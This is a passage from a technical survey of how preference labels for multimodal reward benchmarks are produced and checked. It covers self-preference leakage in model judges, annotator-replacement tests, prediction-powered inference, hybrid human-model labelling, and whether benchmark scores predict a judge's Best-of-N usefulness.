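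In one experiment, the generators provided preference labels by choosing between pairs of responses, and the students learned from those choices rather than by copying answers the generators had written. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% from copying. A model therefore seems to pass on its preferences less by labelling responses than by writing them. This is a single text-only comparison, but it suggests that dataset makers should consider who wrote the responses at least as carefully as who labelled them.

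The judges were generally no better than chance at guessing which answers their own students had written. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so each student had picked up a distinctive style. In a later test with Gemini 2.0, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model neutralised the style of the answers. The judges seem to favour a familiar style without knowing where it comes from. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing, where more than one answer can be good.

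These scores compare judges with each other, so a further test used human labels. Li, Sun and colleagues collected pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's response more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 points. The test had no unrelated judge for comparison, so part of this difference could come from a general preference, such as one for longer answers.

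Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias didn't help, and neither did paraphrasing the responses. Asking it to reason first reduced the difference only to 15.6 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the difference to 7.3 points.

GPT-4V labelled VLFeedback, which supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench and also serves as training data for reward models. A reward model trained on VLFeedback may have learned GPT-4V's preferences, or even been trained on some of the test pairs. Removing the overlapping pairs would solve only the second problem. To measure the first, researchers could have two unrelated models draft labels for the same pairs and check whether each judge scores higher on the labels drafted by the model it is related to.

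## When can model labels replace or extend human ones?

Model labels are so cheap that whether people can label a dataset depends largely on its size. In 2024, Li, Xie and colleagues paid about $0.004 per sample for GPT-4V to rate VLFeedback. At that price, rating all 82,400 instructions cost about $330 and produced 399,400 preference pairs.

Human labels cost far more than model labels. Hu and colleagues paid annotators $85 an hour for MMRB2, and Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour for Multimodal RewardBench. Li and colleagues relied on volunteers, who took about 65 seconds to check each VL-RewardBench pair. If three annotators each judged the same 1,000 pairs at that speed, they would need about 54 hours in total.

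| Labeller | 1,000 pairs | 399,400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, at VLFeedback's 2024 price | Under $1 | $330 |
| Three annotators at $85 an hour | $4,600 | $1.8 million |
| Three annotators at $250 an hour | $13,500 | $5.4 million |

These human budgets are probably too low. Hu and colleagues dropped about half of their rated pairs, which doubles the cost of each pair kept. Their annotators also scored several criteria and wrote explanations, which must take longer than 65 seconds. A model judge that reasons at length costs more than GPT-4V did here, but even at ten cents a pair, labeling 1,000 pairs would cost $100.

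The exact ratio of human to model labelling costs is uncertain. Li, Xie and colleagues put GPT-4V's cost at 1/45 of the human cost, but their table lists $0.50 per sample for an earlier human-labelled dataset, which is 125 times GPT-4V's cost. With either ratio, a team can afford to have people label a test set of 1,000 pairs, but few teams could pay people to label a training set of 400,000.

### Model labels as training data

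Training data can also contain more errors than a test set, as long as the labels are informative on average. Li, Xie and colleagues checked this by training one VLM, Qwen-VL-Chat, on VLFeedback pairs labelled separately by GPT-4V's ratings, by always choosing the longest response, and by always choosing GPT-4V's own response.

| Training | MME perception score | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,439 | 45.7 |
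| GPT-4V's ratings | 1,540 | 49.9 |
| Longest response chosen | 1,334 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4V's response chosen | 1,210 | 45.9 |

Both benchmarks test visual skills. GPT-4V's ratings helped much more than simply preferring longer responses or GPT-4V's own, so the ratings must reflect more than those two preferences. However, training the model to imitate GPT-4V's responses, without any preference labels, did slightly better on both benchmarks (1,583 and 50.7).

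Li, Xie and colleagues also report that their model labels improved VLMs more than the human corrections in RLHF-V did. RLHF-V covers only faithfulness to the image, so the result may reflect the wider range of VLFeedback's prompts and criteria as well as the quality of its labels. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites contrary evidence for text, a 2023 comparison by Mohta and colleagues in which models trained on model-generated labels consistently did worse than models trained on human ones.

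### The Alternative Annotator Test

Using model labels in a test set requires stronger evidence than an agreement rate. A model that matches the human majority on 75% of pairs may do better or worse than a typical annotator, depending on how much people disagree.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with individual annotators instead of a fixed threshold. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers then take these steps:

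1. They leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, they check whether the model or the person left out matches more of the remaining annotators. The two can also tie.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
4. They subtract a margin from the person's share, because model labels cost less. The recommended margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
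5. They test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share. If so, the model wins against that person.
6. They repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people and a model label 100 preference pairs. With annotator A left out, the model and A match the other two equally well on 60 pairs, the model is closer on 18, and A is closer on 22. The model therefore does at least as well as A on 78% of pairs, and A does at least as well as the model on 82%. If the model is allowed a margin of 0.2, its rate must exceed 62%, which it clearly does. A margin of 0.1 raises the threshold to 72%, and 100 pairs are too few to establish that the model exceeds it.

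A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the choice of margin often decides the result. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, every model failed on all but one dataset when the margin was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3. The recommended margins are most lenient for experts, whose labels are the most expensive but presumably also the hardest to replace. Calderon and colleagues accept other margins if researchers can justify them, for example by how serious a labelling mistake would be. Mistakes are serious in a test set, so a margin of 0.1 or less seems more sensible, with more items to compensate for the stricter margin.

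Two of the paper's ten datasets involve images. In the first, six skilled annotators scored skin lesions on features that can indicate melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six annotators, GPT-4o-mini against four, Gemini 1.5 Flash against one and GPT-4o against none. Two of the four models therefore passed, although the paper's text groups this dataset with those that "almost all" models passed. All four did well on colour but poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion is asymmetrical. In the second dataset, crowd workers described abstract tangram figures, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed.

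Neither image task involves choosing between two responses. The closest match among the ten datasets is MT-Bench, a text-only dataset in which three experts compared conversations with different models. None of the six models tested as annotators beat any of the experts. But each comparison had only about two annotators, so when one was left out, the model and that person were each scored on agreement with a single other person, whose choice is a noisy standard.

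Hiring three experts in a specialised subject is often too expensive. Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant in which one expert and several non-experts label the same small sample. The model passes if it matches the expert better than the non-experts do, once the margin is applied. This would suit Multimodal RewardBench's 30 college subjects, but even a poor model can pass if the non-experts know little about the subject.

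### A test that doesn't need the same annotators

The Alternative Annotator Test requires a fixed group of people to label a shared set of items. Large projects often spread items across many annotators or don't publish who labelled what. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, replace individual labels rather than individual people. Their test, the AltRA-Test, measures how much agreement among labels changes when a model supplies one of them:

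1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and take three human labels for each.
2. Calculate how well those labels agree, using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.
3. Replace one of the three labels for each item with the model's label and calculate agreement again.
4. Repeat the process several hundred times.

The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, agreement among the mixed human and model labels stays within a margin of the all-human agreement. The margin is 10% of the disagreement among people, so it is wider on subjective tasks than on tasks where people nearly always agree. If human agreement is 0.50, agreement among the mixed labels must exceed 0.45, and if human agreement is 0.90, it must exceed 0.89.

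In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Results were similar on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photos with known labels, where Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the other 36.

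Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. No model passed on Flickr8k-Expert, where people rated how well captions fit images. Human agreement there was 0.87, and the closest model lowered it to 0.85.

The results are less informative for preferences. Human agreement was only 0.12 in the two datasets of preferences between generated images and 0.04 in the video preference dataset. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when agreement is below 0.2, because the labels then share too little information for a pass to mean much. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. A better first step for such data would be to write clearer criteria for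 annotators and see whether agreement rises.

Discarding disputed pairs would also raise agreement, but a test run only on the remaining pairs would cover just the clear cases, and the model would have to label the close ones too. Researchers should run the test on a random sample of pairs before removing any.

The AltRA-Test still needs at least three human labels per item, so Arena's votes don't qualify, because each conversation there has only one voter. A team could recruit people to relabel about 100 of those conversations. At 65 seconds per label and $85 an hour, three labels per conversation would cost about $460.

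### Biases that both tests can miss

A model can pass either test and still favour particular models' responses. Suppose 10 of 100 test pairs include a response written by the labelling model, and it wrongly picks its own response in 4 of them. These errors lower its overall agreement with people by only four percentage points, well within a margin of 0.2. But they make 40% of its labels on those 10 pairs wrong, which is enough to distort any ranking that includes the model.

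Testing each group of items separately can reveal such problems. Omar and colleagues did this with groups of annotators instead of items on DICES-350, a text-only dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the annotators were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed in the Latinx group.

For preference pairs, researchers could group items by which model wrote the responses. If six models each contribute a response to a third of the pairs, as in the general part of Multimodal RewardBench, a sample of 300 pairs would include about 100 for each model. Labelling all 300 would cost about $1,400 under the same assumptions. Other useful groups include pairs in which the better answer is shorter and pairs in which only one response contains images.

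Grouping cannot reveal errors that people and the model share, such as a preference for detailed answers with invented facts. Finding these errors requires pairs with known answers.

### Correcting a model's average with a few human labels

Researchers often need only an average, such as how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's. In that case, individual model labels can be wrong as long as people measure the average error on a random sample. The method is called prediction-powered inference:

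estimate = model's average on the large set + (people's average − model's average on the shared sample)

Suppose a model labels 5,000 pairs and picks A in 62% of them. On 300 other pairs that both people and the model label, people pick A in 55% and the model picks A in 61%. The model overstates A's win rate by 6 points on these shared pairs, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

The correction removes the model's bias on average, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for its variance, which can be written as:

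variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − g²)/m

Here *p* is the model's average on the large set of *n* pairs, *m* is the number of shared pairs, *d* is the share of those on which the model and people disagree, and *g* is the gap between their averages. If they disagree on 24% of pairs, the variance is 0.62 × 0.38/5,000 + (0.24 − 0.06²)/300 = 0.00084, which gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Using only the 300 human labels also gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so adding the 5,000 model labels does not make the estimate more precise.

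A tuned version gives the model less weight:

estimate = people's average + λ × (model's average on the large set − model's average on the shared sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the model's labels, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The best value of λ depends on how closely the model's labels follow people's. In this example it is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 55 + 0.49 × 1 = 55.5%.

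Statisticians have long used another correction, the Rogan-Gladen method, for imperfect medical tests. It estimates how often the model agrees with people when they prefer A and when they prefer B, then solves for the win rate that would produce the model's 62%. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that it is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples, and the difference is considerable here.

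| Method | Estimated win rate for A | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 model labels, uncorrected | 62% | 0.7 points, ignoring bias | Not comparable |
| 300 human labels alone | 55% | 2.9 points | 300 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 56% | 2.9 points | About 300 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 55.5% | 2.5 points | About 400 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 57% | 5.0 points | About 100 |

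The tuned version makes the 5,000 model labels worth about 100 extra human ones. Collecting more model labels would barely help, since even an unlimited number would raise the total to only about 407 equivalent human labels. Using a better labeller would help much more. If the model and people disagreed on 10% of pairs instead of 24%, the same sample would be worth about 760 human labels.

Real data can be less favourable than this example. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes 5,360 human comparisons involving an older GPT-4 model, which won about 76% of them. Across the full dataset, GPT-5.2's labels matched the human ones 68.34% of the time. If the same rate holds for the GPT-4 comparisons, always choosing GPT-4 as the winner would match the human labels more often than GPT-5.2 did. The basic method would then be less precise than using the human labels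 alone, whatever win rate GPT-5.2's labels gave, because *d − g²* would always exceed the variance of the human labels. Tuning matters most in such cases because it can reduce the model's weight to almost zero.

The same correction works for judge accuracy. Suppose a judge matches a labelling model on 80% of 5,000 pairs. On 300 pairs that people also labelled, it matches the model 79% of the time and people 72%. Its corrected accuracy is 80 + (72 − 79) = 73%. If the judge scores well partly because it is related to the labelling model, that 7-point gap includes the advantage, and the correction removes it. Researchers need to calculate the gap separately for each judge, since an unrelated judge may have a much smaller one.

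The correction is valid only if the pairs that people label are a random sample. If people label mainly disputed pairs, the measured gap won't apply to the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this requirement for rankings. It lets researchers use earlier results to choose which models people compare next, and adjusts the calculation to account for those choices. Every version of the method produces an average with a margin of error. It doesn't make individual model labels more accurate, so a team can't use it to correct the labels in a set of test pairs.

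### Sending only some pairs to people

A team that needs reliable labels for individual pairs can use a model to label the easy ones and pay people to label the rest. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pairs and mislabels 10% of the 750 it labels with high confidence and 30% of the other 250, for 150 errors in total. If people relabel the 250 low-confidence pairs and get 2% wrong, 80 errors remain. If they relabel 250 random pairs instead, about 118 remain. Either way, the human labels cost a quarter of what they would for the full set.

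Several research projects train systems to choose whether a person or a model should label each item. *Hybrid Preferences*, a text-only project from 2024, does this for preference pairs. More general methods, known as learning to defer, train a system to decide when to pass a case to an expert.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2026) divides labelling among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and people. Two thresholds on the fast model's uncertainty determine which of the three labels each item. The method sets these thresholds from a labelled sample so that, with high probability, the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit. On common benchmarks, this reduced annotation costs by 78.51%.

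Even with a limit on the overall error rate, errors can be concentrated in one kind of pair. In the example above, 75 of the 80 remaining errors are on pairs where the labelling model was confident. If it confidently prefers longer answers, those errors will mostly favour models that write long answers. Uncertainty therefore helps find hard pairs but not biased labels, so people also need to check a random sample of the pairs the model labelled confidently.

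*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes preference data for training text-only reward models, takes almost the opposite approach. Its annotators start with pairs that have an objective answer and little controversy, because preferences on many other pairs are extremely ambiguous. If an annotator can't decide, the team discards the pair. Discarding unclear pairs makes sense for training data, but in a test set it would remove the close calls that a judge will face in use.

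Human labels aren't always independent of models. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could use search engines and leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, and models checked some of the objective pairs in advance. This probably made the labels more factually accurate, but they may contain some of the same biases as model-drafted labels. A test set that allows such tools should record when annotators used them.

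### Panels of judges from different families

A panel of models is a cheap alternative to a single labeller, and Pomms showed that combining judges can reduce self-preference. However, choosing judges from different companies doesn't remove this bias if one judge is related to a model whose response it is judging.

Suppose a panel of three judges decides by majority vote. Two are each right 80% of the time, independently, and the third always votes for responses from its own model family. When the family's response is better, the panel needs only one more correct vote, so it is right 96% of the time. When the other response is better, both unbiased judges have to be right, so the panel is right only 64% of the time. Three independent, unbiased judges with 80% accuracy would be right about 90% of the time in both cases.

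A safer design uses a larger pool of judges and, for each pair of responses, picks three that aren't related to the models that produced the pair. Comparing company names isn't enough to find unrelated judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of family preference in panels, cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

Panels don't always show a clear bias towards their own model families. *CAREBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark on risks to children, uses three models to grade responses, including their own. The judges showed no strong leniency towards their own families, and the comparison between models was stable across grading methods. The benchmark weights the judges using human labels. A plain average agreed less well with people, with a kappa of 0.50, so a small human sample is useful even when a panel supplies nearly all the labels.

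### A procedure for mixed labels

The following procedure is for a test set. It costs more than labelling everything with one model, but people need to judge only part of the data.

1. **Use known answers where they settle the question.** Have people check the reasoning behind a correct answer if the test is meant to cover reasoning. Neither step requires a model's preference.
2. **Have people label a random sample first.** Take at least 100 of the remaining pairs, with three people per pair and no model drafts, before filtering out easy or disputed pairs. If people hardly agree, revise the instructions before using any model labels.
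3. **Choose the labelling models pair by pair.** Exclude any model that wrote either response, along with models that share parts or training data with it. Since most strong models will later take the test as judges, use at least two unrelated labellers and keep their verdicts separate. Testers can then leave out labels from a judge's own relatives.
4. **Test the labellers on the human sample.** Run the AltRA-Test, or the Alternative Annotator Test if the same people labelled every pair. Check the results by response author, length and format, and collect more human labels for any group that is too small to test.
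5. **Send the remaining difficult pairs to people.** These include every kind of pair on which the models failed the test, pairs on which the labellers disagree, and pairs on which a verdict changes when the responses swap places. Add a random share of the pairs on which the models agree confidently.
6. **Publish the origin of each label.** A description such as "GPT+Human", which *Omni-Reward* uses for all of VL-RewardBench, can't show which labels might favour which judge. Each pair should list the models that wrote the responses, the person, model or known answer that decided the label, and every individual verdict, including ties. For model labels, add the exact version, the prompt and the order of the responses. For human labels, add an anonymous annotator number and whether the person saw a model's suggestion. Publish the discarded pairs too, with the reason for removing each one.

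## Do the labels predict how useful a judge is in practice?

Developers often use a judge for Best-of-N, where a model writes N responses to a prompt and the judge picks one. If a dataset's labels measure something useful, judges that score higher on the dataset should also pick better responses. To check this, researchers let several judges choose from the same responses, measure how much each judge's choices improve the results, and correlate those improvements with the judges' scores on the dataset.

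### What six or seven judges can show

For VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues tested six prompted judges on questions from MMMU-Pro. Two 7B models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each wrote eight responses per question, and the judges compared them in pairs. When GPT-4o chose among the responses, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Judges with higher benchmark scores tended to produce larger accuracy gains, with a correlation of 0.946 for Qwen2-VL's responses and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision's.

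Hu and colleagues ran a similar check on MMRB2 with seven judges, one outside test for each of the four tasks, and a stronger and a weaker model generating the responses. Each judge picked one of eight responses through a knockout tournament. The correlation between the judges' accuracy on MMRB2 and the results on the outside tests was above 0.8 in every case. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a visual reasoning test, rose from 32% to 45%.

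Hu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges because these models often do the scoring in such tests, and a judge could gain by picking responses it would later score highly. They also removed the MMRB2 pairs that came from one of the outside tests. Li and colleagues do not report removing overlapping pairs, although some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs use MMMU-Pro questions.

Correlations based on only six or seven judges are very uncertain. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.946 among six judges is compatible with a true value from 0.58 to 0.99, and a correlation of 0.8 among seven judges with one from 0.12 to 0.97. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the consistent results on MMRB2, but those results all rely on the same seven judges.

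General ability could also drive both the benchmark score and the Best-of-N gain. A stronger model tends to do better on any benchmark, and a model that can solve an MMMU-Pro question can pick the response that matches its own solution. If general ability correlated at 0.95 with both measures, they would correlate with each other at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 with no other link between them. Measuring how well each judge answers the questions itself would show whether the preference labels add any information. Even a real correlation across weak and strong judges is of little help in choosing between two similar ones.

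### A scorer trained on altered captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, gives reasons to doubt that benchmark scores predict usefulness. Its reward model is a small scoring layer on top of Qwen3-VL, whose own parameters stay frozen. The layer reads the model's internal values at an intermediate stage, averages them over the words of a response, and computes a weighted sum:

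score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here the *h* values are the averages and the *w* values are the weights that training adjusts. The version built on the 2-billion-parameter (2B) model has only 2,048 of these weights.

The layer learns to score human-written captions above altered copies in which, for example, a red fence becomes blue. This training uses no preference labels. About two thirds of the alterations replace words for colour, number, size or position. Others reorder sentences, attach the end of another caption or substitute a caption from a different image. A program can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. The team uses preference labels only once, when it chooses which layer to read using Multimodal RewardBench.

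The 32B version beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, but the lead comes entirely from one part of the benchmark.

| Part of VL-RewardBench | 32B caption scorer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| General requests | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| Hallucinations | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| Reasoning | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| All pairs | 72.4% | 65.8% |
| Average of the three parts | 64.9% | 62.4% |

Hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark, and many of them differ by an error that someone added or corrected, much like the scorer's training pairs. GPT-4o is also an old model to compare against. On MMRB2, the scorer averaged 59.9%, about the same as GPT-4o, while the same Qwen3-VL-32B model reached 64.6% when only prompted to judge.

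An accidental bias toward short or long responses can also change a scorer's overall result. On the Multimodal RewardBench questions where the right answer is always "unclear", the 2B scorer was right 99.8% of the time and the 8B scorer 18.7%. The team attributes this gap to length, because the 2B scorer gives longer responses lower scores and the 8B scorer gives them higher ones. The 2B scorer therefore has the higher overall score, 70.8% to 65.9%, even though the 8B scorer is better at judging general requests, knowledge, mathematics and code.

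### Two scorers with the same score

To see how the choice of alterations affects a scorer, the team trained two 2B scorers. One learned from alterations that clearly lowered the match between text and image, as measured by an older model called CLIP, and the other from alterations that barely changed it.

The two scorers scored about the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second scorer did better on the hallucination pairs (78.4% vs. 72.0%) but worse on the reasoning pairs (56.8% vs. 63.4%). There are only about 317 reasoning pairs, so the gap on those could be due to chance.

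A developer who looked only at the first benchmark would see two equally good scorers, but the relevant part of the second benchmark separates them. This is a reason not to rely on a single overall score, and a weaker reason to doubt benchmarks in general. The cause of the difference is unclear, because CLIP processes only the beginning of a long caption and many of the alterations it missed came after that point.

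### Measuring hallucination with CHAIR

The next experiments used a measure called CHAIR to count hallucinations without asking people. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure, which covers 80 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of labelled photos. A program finds the objects that a caption mentions; for example, it counts "player" as a person. It then checks them against the objects that people labelled in the photo or mentioned in their own captions. Both sources are needed because people's captions don't mention everything they see, and the labels leave out some things that people would call a table.

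CHAIR has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

Rohrbach and colleagues defined the second version, CHAIRₛ, for sentences, but researchers now apply it to whole captions, as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) does. If a caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, and the photo has no bench, one of its three objects is absent, but under CHAIRₛ the whole caption counts as hallucinated.

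A longer caption is more likely to mention an object that isn't in the image, so a model can lower CHAIRₛ, the share of captions with at least one such object, just by writing less. In one test of Qwen3-VL-2B, whose captions averaged 245 words, CHAIRₛ was 44.6%, though only 8.3% of the objects mentioned were absent from the image. Neither CHAIRₛ nor CHAIRᵢ, the share of mentioned objects that are absent, detects a wrong colour, a wrong count or an omission.

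### Better choices, lower scores

The scorers chose from 16 captions per photo, generated by Qwen3-VL-2B or 8B. The table shows the average CHAIRₛ over four sets of 500 prompts, where lower is better.

| How the caption is chosen | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| The model's single default caption | 37% |
| At random from 16 | 39% |
| By the 8B scorer trained on altered captions | 40% |
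| By a 2B scorer retrained on the model's own checked errors | 32% |
| The best possible choice | 8% |

Training on altered captions made the scorer good at spotting an inserted error. In a separate test, every scorer ranked a caption above a copy with one error at least 93% of the time. But that skill didn't help the scorer find the most truthful of 16 real captions, which differ in many ways.

Instead of the altered captions, the team used 3,462 pairs of responses written by Qwen3-VL to retrain the scorer. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt. The team checked captions with CHAIR and checked responses to questions against known answers. Questions supplied 70% of the pairs. Using the retrained scorer reduced the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image by 5.1 percentage points compared with the model's default captions.

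The training pairs came from the same pools of responses as the test. A more convincing result is that the reduction was still 4.1 points when the team left one of the two caption sets out of training and tested on it. The team used CHAIR both to label the training pairs and to measure the result, so the experiment shows that the captions mentioned fewer absent objects, but not that they were more accurate overall.

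After retraining, the scorer's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. On the hallucination pairs it fell from 76.9% to about 69%, even though the scorer had become better at avoiding hallucinated captions. The paper's abstract reports a drop on every reward benchmark, but in the detailed results, accuracy on MMRB2's reasoning pairs rose from 53.3% to 53.9%, and a 4B version gained a point on VL-RewardBench.

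Benchmark scores also poorly predicted how well a method would choose correct responses to 500 hard questions about photos. The simplest method, choosing the response to which the untrained 2B model assigned the highest probability, scores about 57% on VL-RewardBench, ten points below the 2B caption scorer. Yet when choosing from the 8B model's responses, the simplest method was right 76.0% of the time and the caption scorer 77.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both did much better than taking the most common answer, which was right 66.8% of the time. On two standard sets of questions, where the most common answer was more reliable, taking it beat the caption scorer by 1.4 to 3.8 points. How much a scorer helps therefore depends partly on the kind of mistakes the responses contain.

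### Learning who wrote the text

The same team also tried getting free labels by marking the human caption for each image as better than one written by Qwen3-VL-2B. The resulting scorer was right on only 36% of pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. In Best-of-16 selection, about 42% of the captions it chose mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, a higher rate than with random choice.

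The team concludes that this scorer had learned to tell human writing from model writing. Models wrote both responses in the long benchmark pairs, so preferring the more human-sounding one would not help the scorer find the correct one, and in practice it tended to select the wrong one. A control supports this explanation. When the team used the model's captions as the chosen responses and altered copies of them as the rejected ones, accuracy was 68.9%. Model-written text is therefore usable as training data as long as both responses in a pair have the same author, but pairing human text with model text is risky even if every label is right.

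### Other judges trained without human labels

The caption method extends earlier work on text. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer the real continuation of a web document to one from another document. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text steadily improved the models' scores on two text-only reward benchmarks.

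Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained a judge that explains its verdicts. They started from Llama 3.2 11B and used only its own output:

1. For captions and other long answers, the model writes a response and then a version with deliberate errors.
2. For questions with short answers, it answers 16 times. The most common answer becomes the chosen response, and a different answer becomes the rejected one.
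3. The model judges each pair in both orders. Lin and colleagues keep its reasoning only if it picks the chosen response both times.
4. They train the model on that reasoning and repeat the process with the improved judge.

The judge's average over the three parts of VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3% to 53.8% after four rounds, although the abstract gives 51%. Hallucination accuracy fell from 52.9% after the second round to 42.6% after the third. On Multimodal RewardBench, the judge improved only from 49.9% to 53.9%. It beat GPT-4o by about one point on VL-RewardBench's general requests but trailed it by 16 points on hallucinations and 11 on reasoning.

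Using the most common answer worked better than using the known correct one, partly because more pairs remained after the third step, which gave the judge more training data. Lin and colleagues also suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, and then learn from those reasons. They tested the judge on the two benchmarks but not as a selector, so its usefulness for Best-of-N is unknown.

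Overlap between training and test data can make judges trained on existing labels look better than they are. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 released pairs also appear in RLAIF-V's training data. Models fully trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen them, but had no advantage on the other pairs.

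### Why the findings differ

The studies that found strong correlations compared general-purpose VLMs, which differ widely in ability. The caption scorers use the same family of frozen models and differ mainly in their training pairs, so they vary much less in general ability, which may be what a benchmark score predicts best.

A trained scorer's benchmark score can still be informative. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 text-only reward models by having each choose from 16 responses to prompts from seven outside tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated with their Best-of-16 results at 0.87. The uncertainty is about 0.05 either way, or somewhat more because many of the models share a base model or training data. The benchmark's prompts didn't overlap with the outside tests, but the models varied in size and base model, so general ability may again explain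 part of the correlation.

A judge's usefulness also depends on what it is used for. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly writes responses and learns to write more of the kind that score well. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring ones gave poor results because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. *You Only Judge Once* describes a 4B reward model that leads open models on six multimodal benchmarks and improved another model's open-ended answers through reinforcement learning. This shows that a high-scoring reward model can be useful for training, but not that a lower-scoring one would have done worse.

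A scorer that is good at choosing captions may not be good for training. In the caption-scorer study, training Qwen3-VL-2B on preference pairs labelled by the checks lowered CHAIRₛ from 44.6% to 41.4%, while training on randomly labelled pairs lowered it to 41.2%. Pairs picked by the 8B caption scorer lowered it to 39.0%, but they also made the captions 7% shorter.

A developer can test a judge on responses from the model it will be used with instead of relying on these correlations. The test requires no preference labels if the responses can be scored automatically, for example with CHAIR or against a known answer. It requires many prompts, because even with 2,000 sets of 16 captions, the margin of error on the 5.1-point improvement was two points.
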